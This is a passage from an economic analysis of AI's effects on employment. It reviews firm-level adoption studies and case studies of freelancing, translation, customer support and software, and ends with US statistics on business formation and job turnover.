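A newer study from Denmark's central bank follows firms for another year and reaches a different result. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, used an official survey of firms' technology to identify those that first used AI in 2023, then tracked their employment through monthly wage records. Because adopters were larger and employed more people in exposed occupations, the researchers compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend, then checked whether adopters had fallen further below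 trend than non-adopters.

Employment at firms that adopted AI was 6 percent lower after two years and 11 percent lower in late 2025. The whole difference came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and their wages did not change. Employment in their occupations exposed to AI was 25 percent below its previous path, compared with 7 percent in other occupations.

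A firm can fall below its earlier growth path while still growing, and the result depends on how well that path predicts what would have happened without AI. If a firm with 100 employees had been growing by 5 percent a year before adopting AI, it would have 116 employees after three more years at that rate. If its growth instead slowed to 1 percent a year for reasons unrelated to AI, it would have 103, or 11 percent fewer than predicted. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would cancel out a slowdown that hit all firms, but not one that mainly hit firms that had been growing quickly, and firms may well adopt AI during a period of fast growth. The much larger shortfall in exposed occupations is harder to explain this way, unless the earlier boom was also concentrated in those occupations.

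The two Danish studies also measure different things. Humlum and Vestergaard looked at whether workers in 11 occupations reported being encouraged to use chatbots. Bonin and colleagues looked at whole firms that reported using AI, which could include systems other than chatbots. The extra year may matter most, since the gap nearly doubled during it. This is consistent with AI improving quickly or taking time to affect hiring, so the null result for 2024 may not hold for 2026.

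In these studies, adoption explains only a small part of the wider decline in employment. Bonin and colleagues find that employment has fallen in Denmark's exposed industries, but that firms that adopted AI account for only about a quarter of the fall. The effect on employment in the whole economy has been very small, because the adopters that fell behind employ too few people to change the total much.

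### Adopters that grew

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 percent at European firms without reducing employment. The gains were mainly at medium and large firms and depended on further spending on software, data and training.

Aldasoro and colleagues' European estimate of a 4 percent productivity gain is surprisingly large compared with what executives report. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29 percent over three years. If the 69 percent of firms using AI accounted for all of that, their average gain was about 0.4 percent, a tenth of the European estimate. The samples and definitions of AI differ, and executives may not notice gradual improvements. But the European estimate may also include advantages that adopters would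 have had without AI, such as better management.

The most optimistic study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), links firms' AI spending through Ramp, a company that processes corporate cards and bills, to employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from online profiles. Two of the three authors work for Ramp and the third for Revelio. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, which excludes brief experiments but also misses staff who use free chatbots. The high-spending group is the top third of adopters by AI spending per employee.

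| | Never adopted | Low AI spending | High AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median growth in the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Estimated effect on employment | – | −0.6% | +10.2% |

Even before they bought AI, adopters were growing faster than firms that never did, so Kharazian and colleagues compare them with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later would, and would spend at a similar rate. In this comparison, employment at high-spending firms rose by 10.2 percent over the two years after adoption, and entry-level employment rose by 12 percent. Low-spending firms showed no significant change.

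The 10 percent gain applies to a small and unusual set of employers. High-spending firms had about 44,000 employees in total when they adopted AI, and low-spending firms had about 768,000. Nearly 95 percent of the workers at adopters were therefore at low-spending firms, which had no detectable gain. The standard error for these firms implies a range from a loss of about 3.7 percent to a gain of about 2.6 percent. Entry-level workers' share of their staff fell by half a percentage point, which is in the same direction as Hosseini and Lichtinger's result.

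It is also doubtful that AI caused the growth at high-spending firms. A startup that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire at the same time, and a third of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of other firms. Comparing early with late adopters doesn't solve this problem if firms tend to adopt AI just as they begin to expand. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, employment at high-spending firms already differed significantly from that of the comparison group, which is more often than would be expected by chance. The estimated gain reaches 57 percent after 24 months, which looks more like the growth of successful young companies than the effect of spending $34 per employee a month.

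The gain is statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and internet firms. It was 13.4 percent there, and employment had not diverged before adoption, which makes this the study's most convincing result. Cheaper production could also lead to expansion most easily at software firms, since AI can write much of what they sell. Kharazian and colleagues advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick one that uses AI. Their evidence supports that advice for small, heavy-spending technology firms, but not for the typical adopter.

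### Why adopters can hold steady while exposed occupations shrink

A firm's total headcount can hide large changes within the firm. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) study 41 countries with a model that splits the effect of adoption into a productivity effect, which applies to the whole firm, and changes in tasks, which affect each type of worker differently. These are similar to the productivity and displacement effects described at the beginning.

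Suppose a firm employs 30 people in jobs exposed to AI and 70 in other jobs. Higher productivity raises its demand for all workers by 5 percent, but AI does 15 percent of the work in the exposed jobs. The firm then needs 30 × 1.05 × 0.85, or about 27, people in the exposed jobs and 70 × 1.05, or about 73, in the others. It still has about 100 employees, but employment in the exposed jobs has fallen by about 11 percent. A study of total headcount would miss this loss, which would show up in a study of employment by occupation.

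Jobs can also disappear at firms that haven't adopted AI. For example, two translation agencies might each have 100 translators and 100 clients. Suppose one adopts AI, needs 20 percent less labour per client, cuts its prices and wins 25 clients from the other. It still needs 100 translators (125 × 0.8), but its rival needs only 75, so the total falls from 200 to 175. A difference-in-differences analysis would show that employment at the adopter had risen by 25 percentage points relative to its rival, and a researcher might conclude that AI creates jobs.

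A similar effect could explain part of the growth that Kharazian and colleagues found, but it doesn't fit the results of Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no gap between adopters and other employers. They also checked whether both groups could have declined together. The 11 exposed occupations stayed at about 20 percent of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5 percent of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their pay. Large spillovers therefore look unlikely in Denmark up to the end of 2024, but nobody has shown the same for later years or for the United States.

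Employers may also react to AI before they use it. A law firm that hasn't bought any AI might stop recruiting trainees because it expects to need fewer of them. Comparing firms like this with adopters that had cut recruitment equally would show no effect, even though AI, or at least the expectation of it, had reduced hiring at both. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible reason for the fall in early-career jobs, alongside changes in the wider economy.

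A firm's employment records also leave out the people who work for its contractors. Klarna's AI assistant mostly took over work from contractors' staff, so even a perfect record of Klarna's own employees would miss many of the job losses. If a contractor hadn't adopted AI itself, a study would count its lost jobs as a decline at a non-adopter.

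## Freelancing, translation, customer support and software

Studies that follow a kind of work instead of a firm can detect losses among contractors and the self-employed. Freelancing on online platforms, translation, customer support and software development are good cases to study because people in all four began using generative AI early.

These cases cover only a small part of the economy. The United States had 170.3 million jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*. About 2.67 million were in customer service, 1.91 million in software development and testing, and 74,000 in translation and interpreting, together 2.7 percent of all jobs. Online freelancers work in many occupations, so the official count doesn't list them separately. If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs in these three groups, total employment would fall by less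 than 0.3 percent.

### Freelance work on online platforms

On platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, clients post small jobs, like writing a product description, and freelancers bid for them. The platforms record every job and payment, so researchers could look for changes within months of ChatGPT's release. The researchers' best-known results cover 2022 and 2023, when AI was much weaker than it is now.

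*AI and Jobs* (2023) applies a difference-in-differences analysis to one platform. After ChatGPT's release, translators' volume of work and earnings fell significantly, while both rose for web developers. A likely reason is that ChatGPT could translate a short text almost unaided but could speed up only part of building a website.

The study also estimates separate effects for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two successive models behind ChatGPT. In some markets freelancers lost work after both models appeared, while in others they gained after GPT-3.5 and lost after GPT-4. A freelancer works faster with a tool that does half of a job, but may become unnecessary once a tool can do nearly all of it. Web developers' gains in 2023 therefore don't show that they have also gained from the coding agents of 2026.

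Estimates of the losses vary widely. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that freelancers offering writing services on Upwork got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. But Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, cites a study in which demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent. Such estimates differ partly because researchers include different freelancers. Most of those in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) had earned nothing before ChatGPT's release, so including them made the average loss smaller. That study also follows freelancers who moved towards programming, a shift that a study of writing jobs alone would record only as a loss.

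Stevens's own study follows the clients, using records from Ramp, the payments company where Stevens works and whose data Kharazian and colleagues also used. It covers firms that bought work on freelance platforms in each of the first two quarters of 2022, and measures how much they later spent on seven such platforms and on the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Share of firms' total spending | Late 2021 | Third quarter of 2025 |
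|---|---|---|
| Freelance platforms | 0.66% | 0.14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% |

More than half of the firms that had used the platforms in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. To test whether AI was the reason, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them little. By the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of spending had fallen 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group, and AI's share had risen 0.8 points more.

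Stevens estimates that the most reliant firms added only 3 cents of AI spending for every dollar they cut from freelance platforms, and that the next group added 30 cents. The paper's numbers are not quite consistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents per dollar, and 3 cents would imply a 33-fold saving, but Stevens reports a 20- to 25-fold saving. Both estimates leave out the time employees spend prompting the AI and checking its output.

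Some of the fall in freelance spending would probably have happened without AI. Stevens grouped firms by how much they spent on freelancers in spring 2022. A firm that hired someone that spring to build a website would count as heavily reliant, and its spending would drop once the website was finished. The most reliant firms had also spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, so their spending may already have been falling before ChatGPT. But finished projects don't explain why these firms also took up AI earlier and spent more on it.

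Freelance markets react faster than employment because clients decide whether to hire for each job. Suppose AI means clients need 30 percent less paid writing. If a typical job lasts two weeks, they can cut their orders by 30 percent within a month. A company with 100 staff writers, 15 percent of whom leave each year, would need a little over two years to make the same cut without layoffs.

Freelance tasks are also usually self-contained. The client describes the task, agrees a price and judges the result. A staff writer may also interview colleagues, know the product and take responsibility for mistakes, so a chatbot that writes equally well replaces only part of the job. Platform data can therefore give early warning of which skills AI can replace, but the percentages found on platforms can't be applied to employees.

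### Translation

Machine translation was widely used long before ChatGPT, so translators provide the longest record of what happens when AI takes over an occupation's main task. Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more.

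People might also use the app more where translators are scarce, so the researchers added an instrumental variable analysis. This method uses only the differences in app use that come from an outside influence, which should affect translators' jobs only through app use. Both this analysis and placebo tests supported the original result. Better machine translation also reduced demand for workers who speak Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German.

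Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that machine translation led to about 28,000 fewer translator positions. According to the trade publication Slator, there were about 78,300 translator jobs in 2023, so the occupation might have been about a third larger without machine translation. Most of the 28,000 would be positions that employers never created, because the number of translators was still growing.

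The national counts below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* and the May 2011 and May 2023 editions. They cover only employees and combine translators, who work with text, with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language.

| | Employed interpreters and translators | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | 25,410 | – |
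| May 2011 | 47,950 | 9.5% |
| May 2023 | 51,560 | 0.6% |

Growth almost stopped around the time Google Translate spread. No occupation can keep doubling every seven or eight years, so growth would have slowed eventually anyway. The comparison between local markets matters because the national figures can't show that the app was responsible.

Since then the occupation has begun to shrink. Translators' share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* shows that the number of jobs, including self-employment, fell from 78,300 in 2023 to 73,900 in 2025, while the self-employed share fell from 32 to 28 percent. That means self-employed jobs fell from about 25,000 to 21,000, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,000. Estimates for such a small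 group are rough, but freelancers seem to account for nearly all of the recent loss. The Financial Times also reports that new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

Translators' pay has also fallen behind, with the median rising 16.1 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5 percent for the median occupation, according to the data site WageDex. At $60,170 a year, translators' median pay is still above the median for all workers, $50,980, but below the mean, which high earners raise to $69,770. The Financial Times describes translators' typical wages as below average for the first time, which is correct if "average" refers to the mean.

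These figures exclude freelancers, whose rates appear to have fallen much further. Many translation agencies now pay freelancers to correct machine translations, work the industry calls post-editing. A translator of television subtitles told the Financial Times that one big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A freelancer would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another interviewee said careful checking was two or three times harder than translating. The Financial Times interviewed only a few translators, but *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) also describes poorly paid post-editing that platforms impose on translators. It adds that the threat is mainly to low-value work, and that technology-related jobs in the language industry are doing quite well.

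The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* describes an experiment on 300 professional translators that had much better results. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the AI model they worked with, translators finished 12.3 percent sooner and earned 16.1 percent more per minute. If payment per text stayed the same, finishing that much sooner would raise earnings per minute by 14 percent, so faster work at unchanged rates could explain nearly all of the gain. In the real market, agencies cut the rates, and an experiment that measures how AI changes productivity can't show who will keep the benefit.

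The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects the occupation to grow by 2 percent between 2025 and 2035. Much of the demand it cites is for interpreters, including sign-language interpreters for video calls. It also argues that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. But that advantage may matter less than it seems, because clients can accept a worse translation if it is cheap enough. Some companies have started publishing machine translations without post-editing, according to the Financial Times.

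### Customer support

In the best-known field study of generative AI at work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined a large company that introduced an AI assistant to its customer support agents in stages. The staggered rollout let them compare agents who already had the tool with similar agents who did not yet have it.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Customer satisfaction remained stable, and far fewer new agents quit. The study measured productivity and retention but did not estimate the effect on the number of jobs.

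The results suggest two ways in which the assistant could reduce hiring. If agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour and the number of issues stays the same, the company needs 13 percent fewer hours of work (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). Better retention could also reduce hiring. A support centre with 1,000 agents that loses 400 a year has to hire 400 a year to stay the same size. If only 300 leave, it hires 100 fewer beginners, even though it hasn't shrunk.

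The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports official figures showing that the number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives are among 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics identified in 2024 as likely to be affected by AI. Employment across all 18 fell by 0.2 percent. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the healthcare industry, it fell by 1.6 percent for the second year in a row.

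The timing of these changes is uncertain. Each annual estimate combines six rounds of employer responses from three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), so the estimates for May 2024 and May 2025 share four of their six rounds. A sudden change in customer support staffing would therefore appear only gradually, and some of the fall recorded for 2025 may have happened earlier.

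The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projects a loss of 141,800 jobs between 2025 and 2035. The occupation lost almost that many in the latest year, so either that year was exceptional or the projection is too optimistic. The Bureau attributes the expected decline to automation, but its examples are self-service systems, social media and mobile apps, which companies were already using before ChatGPT. It also expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation. Employers could cut 130,000 jobs in a year without layoffs by leaving fewer than half of these openings unfilled.

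Some of the American jobs may have moved abroad instead of disappearing. The Philippines is a major centre for outsourced support. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) cites an industry association's figure of 1.68 million people now employed in Philippine contact centres, about 4 percent more than before. That increase of about 65,000 is half the number of jobs that American customer service lost in a year. Philippine centres also serve other countries, so the two figures don't show how many jobs moved, but they make it unsafe to attribute the whole American decline to AI.

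Outsourcing in the Philippines, including back-office work, employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025. Employment was still rising in late 2026, though entry-level opportunities were the weak point, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports that employment growth is slowing while export revenue continues to rise. The head of the main industry association said in September that its strategy had shifted from adding staff to developing skills for AI and higher-value work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Industry associations have reasons to sound optimistic, so their acceptance of slower job growth is stronger evidence than their claim that AI is helping. So far there is no sign of the collapse that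 many predicted.

### Software development

AI has taken over more of the central task in software, writing code, than in most occupations. In a European survey by the job board DevITJobs, 94 percent of respondents said their workplace used AI tools, and 59 percent reported extensive use (Salivio, 2026, *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*). Developers also now write a smaller share of their code themselves. In field experiments covering nearly 5,000 developers, those with an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks a week, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. If every developer gained that much and demand for software stayed the same, employers would need 21 percent fewer developers.

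The number of software developers in the United States has not fallen. It was 1,693,800 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, and 1,717,800 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The Bureau expects it to grow another 10 percent by 2035, partly because companies need people to build AI products and improve computer security. A year earlier, the Bureau had projected 16 percent growth over the decade to 2034.

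Employment in a neighbouring occupation, computer programming, fell by 27.5 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to figures cited in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). Programmers mainly turn designs into code, while developers design software and work out what users need. One would expect this fall if AI replaced people who only write code and helped those who also decide what to build. But firms may have given some programmers the title of developer without changing their work much. Programmers are also a small group, with 92,230 employees in May 2025, about one for every 18 developers.

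#### The pandemic boom and its correction

Software had the largest boom and bust in job advertisements of any field, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). Software advertisements on the job site Indeed more than doubled from their pre-pandemic level by 2022, then fell to about 35 percent below that level by February 2025. An economist at Indeed told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that overstaffing after the pandemic partly caused the weak hiring. Higher interest rates may also have contributed, as discussed earlier.

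Job advertisements can fall below their pre-pandemic level during a correction, so a fall below that level need not be due to AI. A firm that has hired too many people needs fewer new ones than usual until the surplus has gone. Suppose a company needs 100 developers and hired its way up to 130 in 2022. If a tenth of its developers leave each year, it can go two and a half years without advertising a job, even if it never used AI.

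Advertisements began to recover in 2025, about when such a correction might have ended. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US advertisements for software developers rose almost 15 percent between late February 2025 and June 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell 7 percent. Developer advertisements were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. The recovery began just as Anthropic launched Claude Code. The researchers consider the timing hard to ignore but stress that it doesn't prove cause and effect. Other occupations exposed to AI also tended to recover more than the rest. If coding agents were rapidly reducing the need for developers, demand should have weakened during this period.

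More recent data are less encouraging. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that engineering vacancies at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide grew 15 percent in 2025 but only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer than in March. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 239,000 hired in 2022, the peak year. Since January 2024, vacancies have risen 44 percent while hiring has fallen 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that companies find it harder to recruit great engineers, but some may be advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

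#### Junior and senior developers

The recovery has mostly passed beginners by. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and jobs with AI in the title for 37 percent (some were both). Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms has grown by 6 to 12 percent, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index that *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites. The figures come from payroll data up to 2025. South Korea's major technology companies have largely stopped open recruitment of junior engineers, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*

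The field experiments, in which junior developers gained most from AI, don't necessarily contradict this, because the developers in them already had jobs. An assistant that helps a beginner fix a simple bug can also help a senior colleague fix it alone, and the employer decides which of them to pay. The pandemic correction could also have hurt beginners more, since overstaffed firms usually stop recruiting first, but it doesn't explain as easily why employers turned back to senior developers when hiring recovered.

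A shortage of experienced developers could follow, because developers gain their experience through junior work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that developers whose training suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior work until 2030 to 2035, so current employment figures can't show such a shortage. It may also be small if AI has taken over much of the senior work by then.

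### What predicts losses

Losses have been greatest where AI can take over a task that is easy to separate from the rest of the job. The best evidence comes from comparing similar kinds of work, which interest rates and the pandemic should have affected in much the same way. Programmers lost jobs while developers gained them. Freelance translators appear to have lost work while the number of employed translators and interpreters held steady.

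AI can also take over work more easily when its output is simple to check. Developers can run code and test it, and a company can see whether a customer comes back with the same problem. Translation is harder to check because clients often can't read the language they are paying for, but they may still use machines where a mistake does little harm, as in many subtitles. A mistake in a courtroom or a hospital can do far more harm, which may help protect interpreters' jobs there.

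Whether faster work reduces employment depends on demand, as in the elasticity calculation at the beginning. If support agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour, they all keep their jobs only if customers bring 15 percent more issues, and few people contact their insurer more often because its call centre is more efficient. Companies have many more uses for software when it becomes cheaper, which is probably why developers' employment has held up despite larger productivity gains.

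Four cases, chosen because AI reached them early, can't establish how much each of these conditions matters, and the conditions change as AI improves. Translation still needed people for post-editing, until some clients decided they could do without it. Developers now spend more time specifying and reviewing what AI agents write. Their jobs will depend on whether that work continues to need people, and on whether demand for software keeps growing as fast as AI reduces the labour needed to produce it.

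## Official statistics on business creation and job turnover

Governments count new businesses and the jobs that employers add and cut. These counts bear more directly than statistics on employees on the fear that AI is slowing the creation of companies. Employee statistics would miss a translator who starts a business after losing agency work, or a developer who starts one because they no longer need a team to build a product, unless they hired someone. However, the most reliable counts of businesses and jobs take years to appear, and the fastest one consists mostly of businesses that will never employ anyone.

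### The decline before generative AI

American business dynamism was falling long before ChatGPT. *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory* (Akcigit and Ates, 2021) reviews the research on this decline. The three facts most directly about dynamism are that fewer firms enter, young firms account for less of the economy, and jobs move between employers more slowly.

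Researchers know these trends mainly from the Business Dynamics Statistics, an annual government series on firms with employees. The entry rate was around 12 or 13 percent at the start of the 1980s and about 8 percent for most of the 2010s. In an economy with five million employers, a fall from 12 to 8 percent means 200,000 fewer new ones a year. Firms five years old or younger employed nearly a fifth of private-sector workers in the 1980s but only about a tenth by the mid-2010s. The annual job reallocation rate fell from roughly a third of employment to roughly a quarter.

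Akcigit and Ates argue that a slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest could be an important cause of the decline in business dynamism. Whatever the cause, the decline began before generative AI, so a continued fall in job turnover after 2022 at the earlier pace would be no reason to suspect AI.

### What each series counts

Six official American series bear on the question, and they differ in what they count as a business and in how late they arrive.

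| Series | What it counts | Most recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications | Filings for an employer identification number | October 2026, published in November 2026 |
| Projected employer startups | Applicants expected to start paying employees within one or two years | October 2026, published in November 2026 |
| Actual employer startups | Applicants that have started paying employees | Payroll records to the end of 2023 |
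| Business Dynamics Statistics | Firms with employees, and the jobs they add and cut | 2023, published in September 2025 |
| Business Employment Dynamics | Jobs added and cut at private workplaces | First quarter of 2026, published in October 2026 |
| Nonemployer Statistics | Businesses without paid employees | 2024, published in September 2026 |

The Business Dynamics Statistics are the best source for the entry rate, but they offer almost no evidence about generative AI yet. According to the Census Bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025), the series runs from 1978 to 2023. Each year's figures compare one March with the next, so the 2023 edition ends in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

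Most businesses have no employees, and both that series and the quarterly job figures exclude them. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases 2024 Nonemployer Statistics* (2026) states that the nonemployer count comes from tax records and includes most businesses with receipts of at least $1,000 a year. The count would include a consultant who uses AI instead of hiring an assistant, but also someone who drives for a ride-hailing app at weekends. Growth in it would therefore be weak evidence that AI is helping people start businesses.

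### Applications since 2020

Americans filed about 3.5 million business applications in 2019, 4.4 million in 2020 and 5.4 million in 2021, all before ChatGPT was released. The pandemic had moved shopping online, put many people out of work and left many households with savings, and any of these could have led people to register a business.

Business applications have not returned to their earlier level. *The Receipts // Census Bureau Business Formation Statistics*, a compilation on a personal website, puts the average from January 2022 to April 2026 at 450,000 a month, the same as in 2021. Applications have been above that average for most of 2026.

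| Month in 2026 | Applications | Projected to employ someone within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 496,443 | 28,994 | 5.8% |
| June | 531,423 | 29,741 | 5.6% |
| September | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% |
| October | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

US business applications fell by 6.0 percent in October, while projected employer startups fell by 1.8 percent, according to *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026). The September figures come from the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026).

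One industry can cause swings of this size. Retail applications fell by 29.7 percent in February, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026). That was about 32,500 fewer than in January and accounted for the whole fall in total applications, since applications outside retail rose slightly. Retail was still the largest category in June, with 97,096 applications, followed by professional services with 82,990. The information sector, which includes software publishers, had only 12,999, or 2.4 percent of the total, so a doubling of applications to start software companies would be hard to see in the national figure.

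### From application to first employee

The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) projects that 56 of every 1,000 business applications filed in June 2026 will lead to a business with a payroll within four quarters, and 77 within eight. The other 923 may become one-person businesses, take longer to hire or come to nothing.

The share of applications that lead to a payroll used to be higher. Finder, a consumer website, reports that an average of 10.2 percent have done so within four quarters since 2005. If about a tenth of the 290,000 monthly applications in 2019 led to a payroll, they produced about 29,000 employer startups a month, close to what the Census Bureau projects for 2026. On this rough calculation, applications have risen by more than 70 percent since 2019, while employer startups have hardly risen.

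The Census Bureau also counts applications with features that make a payroll more likely, such as coming from a corporation. There were 149,714 of these "high-propensity" applications in June, 28 percent of the total. Only 35,695 applicants gave a date for paying their first wages, 7 percent fewer than in February, although total applications rose by 7 percent over the same period. In early 2026 the Bureau stopped treating applications linked to internet sales as high-propensity and recalculated the whole series, so comparing an old release with a new one can show a drop that is due only to the change in definition.

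Projections of employer startups are a poor guide to what AI has changed, because the Bureau estimates each application's chance of leading to a payroll with a statistical model based on earlier applicants. Suppose AI now lets one in ten founders who would otherwise have hired someone run the business alone. June's applications would then produce about 26,800 employer startups, but the projection would stay at 29,741 until the Bureau updated the model with newer payroll records.

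At the June release, those payroll records ended in the fourth quarter of 2023, so the Bureau could follow applicants for a full year only if they had applied by December 2022. The official number of employer startups within a year of application is therefore a projection for nearly the whole period since ChatGPT's release. The Bureau adds new payroll records once a year and last did so in February 2026, so the autumn releases will have the same limit.

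### How fast jobs move between workplaces

The quarterly job figures are more up to date, and they record actual employment rather than model projections. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) links the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance, covering 9.5 million private workplaces. It compares each workplace's employment in the last month of a quarter with its employment three months earlier.

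In the fourth quarter of 2025, growing and newly opened workplaces added 7.84 million jobs, or 5.9 percent of average private employment of about 133 million. Shrinking and closing workplaces lost 7.25 million, or 5.5 percent. The job reallocation rate, which adds gains and losses together, was 11.4 percent, or 15.1 million jobs.

The quarterly rate can't be compared with the annual rate of about 25 percent, even after multiplying it by four. If a builder hires ten workers for a contract in spring and lets them go in autumn, the quarterly figures include ten jobs created and ten destroyed. The annual figures include none of these changes because they compare one March with the next.

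A comparison over a longer period has to use quarterly figures throughout. DBnomics' *Business Employment Dynamics (BDM)* shows that workplaces added 7.37 million jobs in the third quarter of 1992, when the series begins. Private employment was about 90 million, so the job creation rate was about 8 percent. Employers added slightly more jobs in late 2025, but the workforce was almost 50 percent larger, so the rate was lower.

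The table gives the average quarterly rates for selected years, calculated from the Bureau's figures.

| | Job creation | Job destruction | Job reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 12.1% |
| 2019 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 11.7% |
| 2022 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| 2023 | 6.1% | 5.8% | 11.9% |
| 2024 | 5.9% | 5.7% | 11.6% |
| 2025 | 5.7% | 5.7% | 11.4% |

The reallocation rate fell by about 1.1 points between 2022 and 2025, and about 0.9 points of that came from lower job creation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job gains 7.4 million, losses 7.3 million, during first quarter 2026* covers the newest quarter, and its totals are almost identical to the 7.4 and 7.2 million of the first quarter of 2025. The Bureau had planned to revise the previous five years of data with that release, so the rates in the table may have shifted slightly.

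#### Where job creation fell

New workplaces account for little of the fall in job creation. Each annual figure is the sum of that year's four quarterly figures, in millions of jobs.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by expanding workplaces | 24.7 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Added by opening workplaces | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Lost at shrinking workplaces | 23.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Lost at closing workplaces | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

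Employers created 3.5 million fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2022, and existing workplaces account for 92 percent of the difference. Workplace openings added slightly fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2022, but 13 percent more than in 2019. If AI were already preventing new businesses from forming, one would expect jobs from openings to have fallen most.

Opening workplaces include new branches of existing companies, such as supermarket chains, as well as new companies. The Bureau publishes a separate figure for newly opened firms, which added 1.07 million jobs in the fourth quarter of 2025, about two-thirds of the number at all opening workplaces. That was 3 percent fewer than the 1.11 million they added a year earlier, a decline well within the ordinary movement from quarter to quarter.

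Shrinking workplaces lost the same number of jobs in 2025 as in 2022, although total employment had grown. These losses include jobs that employers such as Klarna cut by not replacing people who leave. AI may have caused some of the losses in 2025, but if so, other causes must have eased by about as much. If AI replaced workers at employers that were still growing, the figures would show only slower growth at those employers. Growth did slow, but that would also be expected after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022.

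#### Small and large firms

Small firms have fared worse than large ones since the boom. Firms with fewer than 50 employees added a net 767,000 jobs in 2022 and 520,000 in 2023, then lost 10,000 in 2024 and 36,000 in 2025. Firms with at least 250 employees gained jobs in each of those years, but their annual gain shrank from 2.2 million in 2022 to 162,000 in 2025.

In these figures, the Bureau divides a firm's job growth among the size groups it passes through. If a firm grows from 40 to 60 employees, the first nine new jobs count as small-firm growth and the other 11 as medium-sized-firm growth. The slowdown among small firms is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of firms outgrowing the category. But small firms rely more on bank loans and have less room to absorb rising costs than larger firms, so high interest rates could have produced the same difference without AI.

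### Few hires and many applications

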